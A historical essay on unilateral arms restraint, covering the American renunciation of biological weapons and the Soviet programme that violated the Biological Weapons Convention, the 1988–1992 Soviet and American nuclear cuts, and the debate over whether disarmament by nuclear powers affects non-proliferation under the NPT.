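The United States began to destroy its biological agents and convert its plants in July 1971, twenty months after the announcement. The press covered the work widely, and the government published more about its research. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme, are certain that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers followed all of this.

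The tour was generous as demonstrative verification, but seeing one harmless building reveals nothing about any other. A foreign navy can count battleships in harbour, whereas a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, much as military software can pass for civilian software.

### From the British draft to the convention

The Soviet Union at first rejected a separate treaty on biological weapons and insisted on one that also covered chemical weapons. In August 1970, nine months after Nixon's announcement, American diplomats at the disarmament talks in Geneva reported signs that the Soviet position might change. By the end of March 1971, the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft of a biological treaty, which a member of Kissinger's staff called a "substantial shift toward our position". The two governments then settled the text largely between themselves and released identical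 drafts on 5 August 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

Nixon's decision removed an obvious obstacle to a ban, because the United States could hardly have promoted one while keeping the weapons. Moscow also had other reasons to agree. Soviet relations with China had deteriorated, the arms race was expensive, and better relations with Washington looked more attractive than before. Both governments seem to have valued the convention mainly as a step towards limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences. Nixon was dismissive of it in private, and his memoirs do not mention the 1969 decision.

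This lack of interest weakened the final text. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony submitted to Congress, Leitenberg (2014) points out that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the convention, says that they "rushed" and "gutted" it. The convention never included the "necessary safeguards" mentioned in Nixon's statement.

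Those deletions mattered because the ban depends on quantity and purpose. Article I, which UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reproduces, prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, as well as weapons designed to deliver them. It does not outlaw any particular germ, so a flask of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. To tell the difference, an outsider needs to know how much a laboratory holds and what its staff intend to do with it, and satellites cannot show either.

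### The secret Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved an expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. This was nearly five months after the identical drafts of the convention and a little over three months before its signing. The programme became a breach of the convention when the convention entered into force in 1975.

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and later expanded its programme to bring in molecular genetics. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland research centre where Leitenberg works, an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat managed a top-secret project, code-named Ferment, to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. Soviet scientists wanted germs that could overcome vaccines and antibiotics and escape detection.

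Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a large military testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) puts the workforce at 65,000, including support staff. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in history.

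The Soviet program achieved less than its size suggests. By 1990 Soviet scientists had shown in tests that 13 agents worked, but the stockpile still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. The Soviet Union planned to deliver them with medium bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

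### How it came to light

Western governments had suspected a violation since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The spores had escaped from a military plant, though Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States and Britain had little idea of the programme's scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its main research centres, defected to Britain.

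The two governments demanded in March 1990 that Moscow close the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing it since 1986 and had considered destroying the stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. Gorbachev had stopped nuclear tests for 19 months without an American response, but he was breaking a treaty that the United States had kept. In mitigation, Leitenberg says that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev and that by 1990 he was losing control of his country.

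Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites to visits. Its negotiators then obstructed the talks on arranging those visits until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid helped convert the Biopreparat and agricultural plants, which foreign visitors could then inspect. Three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether the programme fully ended. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records the Russian government's position that it has no stockpile and does no illegal work.

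### Why the Soviet leadership did it

One explanation for the Soviet weapons program is that Soviet generals never believed Nixon's renunciation. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the military would have rejected American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American weapons research continued after 1969. If Rogov is right, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and the Soviet Union armed out of fear.

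American officials may have strengthened that fear. From 1965 the FBI and the army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. So for more than a year Soviet intelligence received secret reports that contradicted Nixon, before the visible destruction of American stocks had begun.

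Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both statements can be true if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it cheated. He also reports finding no mention of the deception in the Central Committee documents he has seen, but these date from 1986 to 1992 and are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

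Momentum inside the Soviet state better explains why the programme continued. It began when no other country had one. A small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials who oversaw the arms industry kept it going for decades, and around 1970 genetics gave them a new reason to ask for money. They also had help from the American programme, which contained a visible precursor for nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972. The Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions, and Soviet engineers apparently copied them.

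Fear of a hidden American programme also poorly explains the weapons the Soviet Union built. To deter American germ attacks, the Soviet Union would have wanted weapons that could reach American cities, but it never acquired them. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work could be happening, yet the Soviet programme continued even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Mistrust and deception may have made the expansion easier to justify, but its supporters would probably have pressed for it without either.

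### Success with most states, failure with the main rival

The decision directly reduced American armaments. The United States eliminated an entire class of weapon from its arsenal, a step that Alva Myrdal, Sweden's disarmament ambassador, described in 1970 as the only true disarmament since the Second World War. The stockpile was small, but the country also gave up its ability to produce more.

Nixon's renunciation was followed by diplomatic success, since the Soviet Union accepted a separate ban on biological weapons within a year and a half and signed it a year after that. But the Soviet Union also expanded its biological weapons program, a worse result than if it had not responded at all. Its signature was a poor signal of its intentions because, without inspections, a government that meant to cheat could sign as easily as an honest one.

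The Soviet programme had grown alongside an active American one for a quarter of a century. American restraint therefore did not necessarily cause the Soviet expansion, and keeping the American weapons would probably not have stopped it. Giving them up did not necessarily leave the United States much weaker either, because Nixon's advisers had already decided that nuclear weapons, rather than germs, would deter a biological attack. But the renunciation failed to influence the Soviet Union, and America's allies in Europe were more exposed to the consequences than Americans were.

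Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 189 parties in April 2026, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. By the UN's count, Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Cost is no obstacle, since Chad's estimated share of the convention's expenses would be $64.

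Many of these members never wanted biological weapons, so each of their signatures proves little on its own. They are still worth more than the French and Italian signatures on the battleship limits of 1922. If the CIA was right in 1964 that most modern states could acquire biological weapons, dozens of governments could have acquired them and did not. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The weapons' limited military usefulness, which the American review identified in 1969, must also deserve some of the credit.

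No president has reversed the American renunciation in 57 years, although only the Biological Weapons Convention and American law prohibit doing so.

### Living without inspections

Insisting on verification in 1971 would probably have meant no treaty, although the Soviet violation is usually taken to show that states should not sign arms treaties they cannot verify. Soviet negotiators had resisted inspections for years in the nuclear test-ban talks, and in the 1990s even a Russian government that had admitted the Soviet programme would not open its military laboratories. The unverified convention at least gave other countries a rule to follow, and when Pasechnik defected it gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand that the Soviet Union end its programme.

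The evidence better supports a narrower lesson, that a state can accept an unverified ban on a weapon when it would remain secure even if its rival cheated. Nixon could take that risk because the United States had nuclear weapons and he saw little military value in biological ones. A government that depended on the weapon, or had no other way to respond to an attack with it, could not take the same risk.

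Members of the convention have tried several times to add checks on compliance. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual reports, which now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Nobody verifies these reports. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

A working group that members set up in 2022 has put verification back on the agenda. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report. Most of the rest is contentious. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about legally binding measures. The group works by consensus, so any one of these states can block the result. On verification, the draft mainly provides for another group to continue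 the discussion. The final session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and the outcome goes to a review conference in 2027. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park suggests that states could unilaterally disclose more about their biodefence programmes and classified biological research. He thinks this would carry little risk and would be more valuable if several countries did it.

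## The Soviet and American cuts of 1988 to 1992

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever other countries did. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw whole categories of tactical nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. The Soviet cuts of 1988 were more convincing evidence of peaceful intentions than the American cuts of 1991, but they drew a much slower response.

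### Tanks out of central Europe

Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and to disband them by 1991. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings. The remaining divisions would lose many of their tanks and be restructured for defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* put the total cuts at 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft, or 18, 27 and 18 per cent of the Soviet totals respectively.

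Kydd (2000) applied his theory of reassurance to Gorbachev's policy, and the 1988 cuts fit his account of a costly signal well. A Soviet government that meant to invade western Europe would have needed tank divisions near the border and engineers to get them across rivers, while one that only wanted to defend itself could spare the six divisions. These made up more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions in the region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. A British minister estimated in Hansard (1988) that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times.

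The number of troops was weaker evidence. Khrushchev had cut four times as many in the 1950s without convincing Washington. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the Soviet Union was running short of eligible recruits anyway, and asked whether it would disband combat units or construction brigades.

Gorbachev also took a political risk that few outsiders could see. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, shows that he decided on the cuts with a handful of advisers and never gave the Politburo the full figures. His foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, urged him to arrange housing for the returning officers, but the government never fully did so. The Archive links the resulting anger in the army to the attempted coup of August 1991. Gorbachev also refused to publish Soviet military spending,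 telling colleagues that it was more than twice the American figure and that revealing this would ruin his new foreign policy. This secrecy made it harder for foreigners to judge how much he was giving up.

### A slow reply from Washington

Two weeks before Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, American intelligence agencies had predicted that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts. While Gorbachev was speaking, a senior CIA analyst told senators that if his office had forecast a cut of that size, "we would have been told we were crazy".

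President-elect Bush met Gorbachev the same day and said he would need a little time to review the issues. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later described the speech as "largely rhetorical". Analysts were divided in an American intelligence estimate, and some thought Gorbachev only wanted a breathing space before resuming the competition. The two leaders did not meet again until December 1989. Western voters were quicker to believe him. Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made it hard to defend military budgets.

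Chernyaev called 1989 "the lost year", and the National Security Archive argues that Bush could have had the nuclear cuts of 1991 at the start of his presidency. The Soviets may have been willing by then, but NATO kept tactical nuclear weapons in Europe mainly to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks, which Gorbachev had only begun to reduce. Bush would have given up more by withdrawing those weapons in 1989 than he did two years later.

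The first American steps came in May 1990, when Bush cancelled a new short-range missile for Europe and the modernisation of nuclear artillery there. In November 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The Berlin Wall had already fallen by then, so the Soviet troop cuts alone cannot explain either step. But Gorbachev contributed to the fall of the Wall as well as making the cuts. In the 1988 speech he also called freedom of choice a principle with no exceptions, and the troops he was withdrawing might otherwise have kept eastern Europe's communist governments in power.

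### What Bush ordered and what he asked for

Bush spoke on television on 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev replied the same way on 5 October. Their announcements and a second pair in January 1992 became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Some of the measures referred to START, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in July 1991 to reduce long-range nuclear weapons.

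| | Bush orders | Bush asks Moscow to | Gorbachev's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Withdraw and destroy all of them | Destroy all of them | Destroy artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Naval tactical weapons | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Do the same | Do the same, destroying "some" |
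| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | – | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Land-based long-range missiles | Take off alert those due for scrapping under START | Do the same, and keep mobile missiles at their bases | Take 503 off alert; keep rail-mobile missiles at their bases |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Modernise only one type of land-based missile, with a single warhead | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

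Everything in the first column was unconditional. According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018), a brief history by a former Pentagon and White House official, only two proposals depended on Soviet agreement. These were talks on subjects such as warhead security and missile defence, and a formal deal to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads each.

The United States withdrew about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 Lance missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with about 400 more that it kept at home. The speech did not cover the bombs for American and allied aircraft. In October NATO announced a large cut in those too, and press reports put the cut at half of about 1,400.

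### Gorbachev's answer

An American delegation reached Moscow at midday on 5 October to explain Bush's plan and press for a good response. Soon after, the Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would deliver that evening. Koch writes that Gorbachev's reply was faster and more generous than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

The Soviet Union responded to Bush's cuts surprisingly quickly, but its willingness to reciprocate was predictable, so Bush took a smaller risk than he appeared to. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (2016) points out that Gorbachev had been urging many of these measures for years. His defence minister had also proposed a ban on tactical nuclear weapons to the American Secretary of State earlier in September 1991.

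Parts of Gorbachev's answer were also less impressive than they sounded. *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (The Black Vault), an American intelligence paper of October 1991, noted that the 503 missiles included some that the Soviet Union had already deactivated. Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert, so taking them off alert changed almost nothing. Gorbachev promised to retire three more missile submarines and to cut to 5,000 long-range warheads under START's counting rules, 1,000 below the treaty's limit, but according to Koch, Soviet planners had intended to do both anyway. He also declared a one-year pause in nuclear testing.

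Gorbachev also offered, if the United States agreed, to destroy all naval tactical weapons and to move the nuclear weapons of front-line air units into central storage. The second offer would have meant removing American bombs from Europe, which Washington and most of its allies would not accept. Koch thinks Gorbachev expected both offers to fail. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, point to another proposal, for talks on a binding and verifiable treaty covering tactical weapons. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

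### The second round, January 1992

Bush turned to long-range weapons in his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992. He cancelled the last version of the small land-based missile, stopped production of the ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile and of a new submarine warhead, and limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft. Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, replied the next day. He ended production of two types of bomber and of long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships. He also added figures to Gorbachev's vague promises about tactical weapons, saying Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based warheads and half of those for aircraft and air defence.

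Bush's most ambitious offer was to reduce American submarine warheads by about a third and leave one warhead on each Minuteman missile if Russia scrapped all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Those missiles were the core of the Russian force, while the United States relied more on submarines. When Bush first raised the idea in September, a physicist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Experts React Favorably* calculated that Moscow would give up three warheads for every American one and predicted, "This isn't going to fly." The two governments did turn the offer into a treaty, START II, within a year, but it never entered into force. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the reduction of long-range weapons in a way that supported American military primacy. The lopsided terms of this offer fit that argument better than the withdrawal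 of tactical weapons does.

### Coup, deficits and unwanted weapons

In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup held Gorbachev prisoner in Crimea for three days, during which the American government did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Even after the coup failed, the Soviet Union looked likely to break up into several nuclear-armed states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, Bush ordered work on a proposal within a week. Officials worried most about tactical weapons because they were small, numerous and widely scattered, and one official called the thousands of nuclear artillery shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen".

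Soviet officials had the same fear. Sokov and Potter report that an opposition movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, thinks the Americans exaggerated the danger, because by early 1991 the Soviet army had moved tactical weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But the last three were the difficult cases, and Kazakhstan's president had just told the Americans he meant to keep the weapons on his territory.

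Koch suggests that American restraint may have helped persuade the republics leaving the Soviet Union to give up their tactical weapons. They might have refused to hand over weapons that would simply enlarge Russia's arsenal, but they had less reason to object if Russia was going to destroy the weapons and the United States was destroying its own. In December 1991 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to send their tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992, and all three did.

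Saving money was a second motive, stronger in Moscow than in Washington. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, which Bidgood and Revill describe as a significant part of the military budget. The American deficit had reached $200 billion in 1990, and Bush had asked his advisers whether military cuts could save money. The American cuts saved little, because the United States had already paid for most of the weapons it was withdrawing. The cancelled missiles would have cost more, but the Senate had voted that month against funding them.

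The American armed forces also wanted to get rid of many of the weapons. A study by the Joint Staff, which works for the country's top military officers, had found nuclear artillery expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become so accurate. The navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. Most of the resistance came from civilians at the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said publicly that short-range nuclear weapons no longer had any military value. But he and his staff considered those based abroad essential for extended deterrence, the United States' promise to protect its allies with its own arsenal, even though several of those allies wanted the weapons removed.

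### A few hours' warning

On the morning of 27 September the senior American diplomat in Moscow, James Collins, briefed Gorbachev and apparently left him a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev to ask for his reaction and obtained his approval for a hopeful public statement about the likely Soviet response. Bush also called Yeltsin and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany before going on television. On 5 October Gorbachev likewise telephoned Bush about an hour before his own broadcast, though he did not brief Yeltsin.

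Reagan had about a day's notice of Gorbachev's test pause in 1985, more than Gorbachev got from Bush, and his officials still took it for propaganda. The length of the warning therefore cannot explain the different result. Bush's call gave Gorbachev a chance to respond before the offer became public, and it came from someone he already worked with. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. The defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to scrap the entire Soviet long-range bomber force.

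### How many weapons went

Corin estimates that the initiatives led the two countries to withdraw "perhaps 17,000" tactical weapons from service, more than any treaty had achieved. He also reports these estimates by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton:

| Tactical nuclear weapons | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 5,495 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 11,410–18,110 |
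| Both | 22,165–28,865 | 5,260 | 16,905–23,605 |

The figure of 17,000 matches the low end of Handler's range. Sokov and Potter prefer "at least 25,000", which is above the high end. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that some estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 were as low as 12,000, which would lower the combined reduction to about 14,000. Neither government has published a full count, and even the American figures are not entirely consistent. Handler believed the United States had 850 Lance warheads to destroy, but records show it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

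The total American stockpile, which includes long-range weapons, is better documented. It fell by nearly half, from 21,392 warheads at the end of 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

### Promises without inspectors

Neither side allowed the other to inspect its cuts. They exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but the Russian reports became less and less informative and then stopped. In 1997 Russia and NATO began to share percentage figures for their cuts, but they stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999.

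American and Russian officials also disagreed about what their promises of "central storage" meant. The Americans took the term to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that would use the weapons. The Russians took it to mean any depot run by their defence ministry's nuclear directorate, including those at naval bases. The head of that directorate said in 2007 that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary. The United States had kept the same option for its navy in a crisis.

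In 2003, five years later than planned, the United States finished destroying the weapons covered by the initiatives. In 2004 Russian diplomats said that their country had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 per cent and had almost finished its reductions. Six months later the Foreign Ministry called the initiatives a gesture of goodwill and said that they did not bind Russia. The US State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had not accounted for several types of weapon. In 2007 a Russian general announced that the ground-launched warheads were gone, and in 2018 the Foreign Ministry said that the initiatives were still "fully relevant".

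Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia probably did what it had promised, and did some of it after disowning the promise. That seems the most likely reading, but nobody can confirm it. A cut of 75 per cent would have left about 3,000 weapons if the Soviet Union had 12,000 in 1991, and about 5,400 if it had 21,700. Gorbachev's proposed treaty would have settled such questions. The two countries agreed in 1997 to explore measures on tactical nuclear weapons, but nothing came of it. Russia has since insisted that the United States first remove its bombs from Europe, and no treaty has ever limited tactical nuclear weapons.

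### Did they give up only what they no longer needed?

Paul Warnke, formerly Jimmy Carter's chief arms negotiator, welcomed Bush's plan in 1991 and added that it "doesn't cost us a damn thing". The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that Russia would have declared its own weapons obsolete and dismantled them anyway. The cuts are the best example so far of Stephen Walt's suspicion that great powers renounce what they no longer want. Each government also protected what it still valued. The United States kept its bombs in Europe and rejected Yeltsin's suggestion to end submarine combat patrols, and the Soviet Union kept its bombers.

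The nuclear cuts were weak signals of peaceful intent, because a hostile government would also have been willing to scrap shells that its own generals found useless. They worked because Bush and Gorbachev no longer needed much reassurance and both feared losing control of the same warheads.

The timing still mattered despite Arbatov's point, because obsolete warheads can sit in depots for years and the Soviet Union had less than three months left when Gorbachev replied to Bush. START, by comparison, had taken about a decade to negotiate. Without the announcements, thousands of tactical weapons might still have been in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan when those countries became independent, and each government could have bargained over them. The officials Koch interviewed all counted the initiatives as a success because the United States had been ready to make its cuts alone, so even partial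 Russian compliance was a gain.

Restraint comes this easily only when both sides lose interest in a weapon at about the same time. In 2001 George W. Bush cited his father's initiatives when he offered to cut the American arsenal by two thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested that the two presidents simply declare a new limit of about 1,000 long-range warheads each. By then Russian leaders were worried about American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, and they refused to go lower unless the United States discussed those too.

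## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and whether cuts by nuclear powers restrain other states

Supporters of American and Russian nuclear cuts have long hoped that these cuts would also influence states without nuclear weapons. If they do, even a cut that a rival ignores might be worth making. Most of the argument concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

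### The bargain and Article VI

The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which all tested one before 1967. The other parties promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while Article IV protects every party's right to civilian nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

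Article VI obliges "each of the Parties" to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces, but it sets no deadline. *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2021) recounts that the American and Soviet drafts contained no duty to disarm. States without nuclear weapons insisted on one to balance their own promise not to acquire such weapons.

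Most of these states think Article VI requires the five to achieve disarmament as well as negotiate about it, and they cite a non-binding 1996 opinion by the International Court of Justice. The nuclear powers tend to treat disarmament as a distant goal and point to their past cuts as progress. Some former officials have been blunter, including John Deutch, a former CIA director, who thought Washington had been unwise to promise "a goal it has no intention of pursuing" (quoted in Sagan, *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, 2009).

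Even on the narrower reading, good faith requires some negotiation. In October 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat*, in Arms Control Today, found no high-level talks among the major powers on reducing the nuclear threat. The Shenzhen statement of November included no promise of cuts.

### Five ways that cuts might matter

The linkage claim, as scholars call it, is that disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states likelier to forgo nuclear weapons and to enforce the rules against those that do not. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to identify every argument for and against it and sorted them into five groups. The evidence for them is uneven:

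| Route | How the nuclear powers' conduct could matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A state that fears a nuclear power needs a bomb less if that power disarms | Indian leaders often cited China's weapons; most other nuclear programmes had little to do with the size of a great power's arsenal |
| Bargaining | Other states accept stricter inspections in return for disarmament | They have withheld support for years, but past cuts seem to have bought little |
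| Norms | Nuclear weapons lose their legitimacy | Many states have joined a treaty banning them, but none that has them |
| Domestic politics | Opponents of a bomb gain an argument at home | Plausible, but hard to trace |
| Psychology | Governments that feel cheated refuse to cooperate, even at a cost to themselves | Good evidence about individuals, less about governments |

Some of these links would be direct, with a state deciding for or against a bomb because of what a nuclear power has done. Others would work through enforcement, since governments that think the nuclear powers have broken their promise may refuse to tighten inspections or punish violators, which makes it easier for other states to cheat. The Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf's summary for policymakers, rates this sense of unfairness as the strongest reason to expect a link.

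Scheinman describes years of futile debate over proposals to strengthen the NPT. One would make the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, the legal standard for verification or nuclear trade. Another would discourage states from abusing their right to withdraw from the treaty. Many non-nuclear states will not accept new duties until they see more disarmament. Some of them may dislike inspections and use slow disarmament as an excuse, in which case further cuts would not change their position.

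Obama's first term offers a rough test. He committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons in April 2009 and signed New START a year later. In May 2010 the NPT's members agreed on a final document at their five-yearly Review Conference. They have not agreed on one since. Scheinman accepts that these conferences tend to succeed when arms control is going well, but sees no direct evidence that such periods change whether states seek a bomb. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* is more sceptical, arguing that Obama's policies did not change developing countries' positions at all. It points out that the Non-Aligned Movement unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of the NPT at a summit in Tehran.

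Knopf argues that non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about decisions suggesting that the nuclear powers do not intend to keep their weapons forever. He thinks American ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be an especially strong signal. The Senate has never approved the treaty, so this part of his claim is untested.

### A statistical test

The simpler claim, that the number of warheads matters, is easier to test. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, used data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and looked for a relationship with three kinds of behaviour:

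1. whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons;
2. whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the weapons;
3. how states voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

Kroenig argued that security, economic and political factors drive states' decisions about proliferation, and that the American arsenal explains little beyond them. He found no evidence that the arsenal was related to any of the three outcomes he tested. The result held when he measured the arsenal in other ways and when he examined parts of the data separately.

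Kroenig had put the argument more plainly in an earlier newspaper article, *Why the U.S. needs its oversized nuclear arsenal*. The United States had been cutting its arsenal since 1967 and, as far as he could see, had never got any credit for it. He thought it implausible that leaders in Iran, Brazil or Turkey considered the arsenal's exact size at all.

These findings should lower expectations of what cuts in arsenal size can do, but the data have limits. The American arsenal has only one size each year, so 67 years of data contain at most 67 different values, however many countries are studied. The arsenal grew for roughly the first third of the period and shrank for most of the rest, while much else was changing. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most studies assume the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear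 technology has become easier to obtain and the NPT did not exist for the first part of the period. Very few states have ever built a bomb, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Leah and Lowther (2017) point out in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* that Kroenig's study also leaves out the deployment of American conventional forces. They doubt that many leaders study the American nuclear arsenal before deciding whether to build a bomb, and think states have more reason to fear American aircraft and precision weapons. The United States became much stronger in conventional weapons during the years when it was cutting nuclear ones. If conventional strength pushed some states towards a bomb while nuclear cuts made them feel safer, the two effects could have cancelled out and produced Kroenig's null result.

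Supporters of cuts complain that critics are attacking a claim hardly anyone makes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is there a link between the nuclear postures of the nuclear weapons states and nonproliferation?* quotes the policy analyst David Shorr, who said he knew nobody who expected cuts to cause "a spontaneous change of heart" in Iran or North Korea. Shorr hoped cuts would shift diplomats' attention away from American policy. Kroenig's data on Security Council votes test part of this idea, but the Council has only fifteen members at a time, and governments make most decisions about inspections and nuclear exports elsewhere.

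### Why simple comparisons mislead

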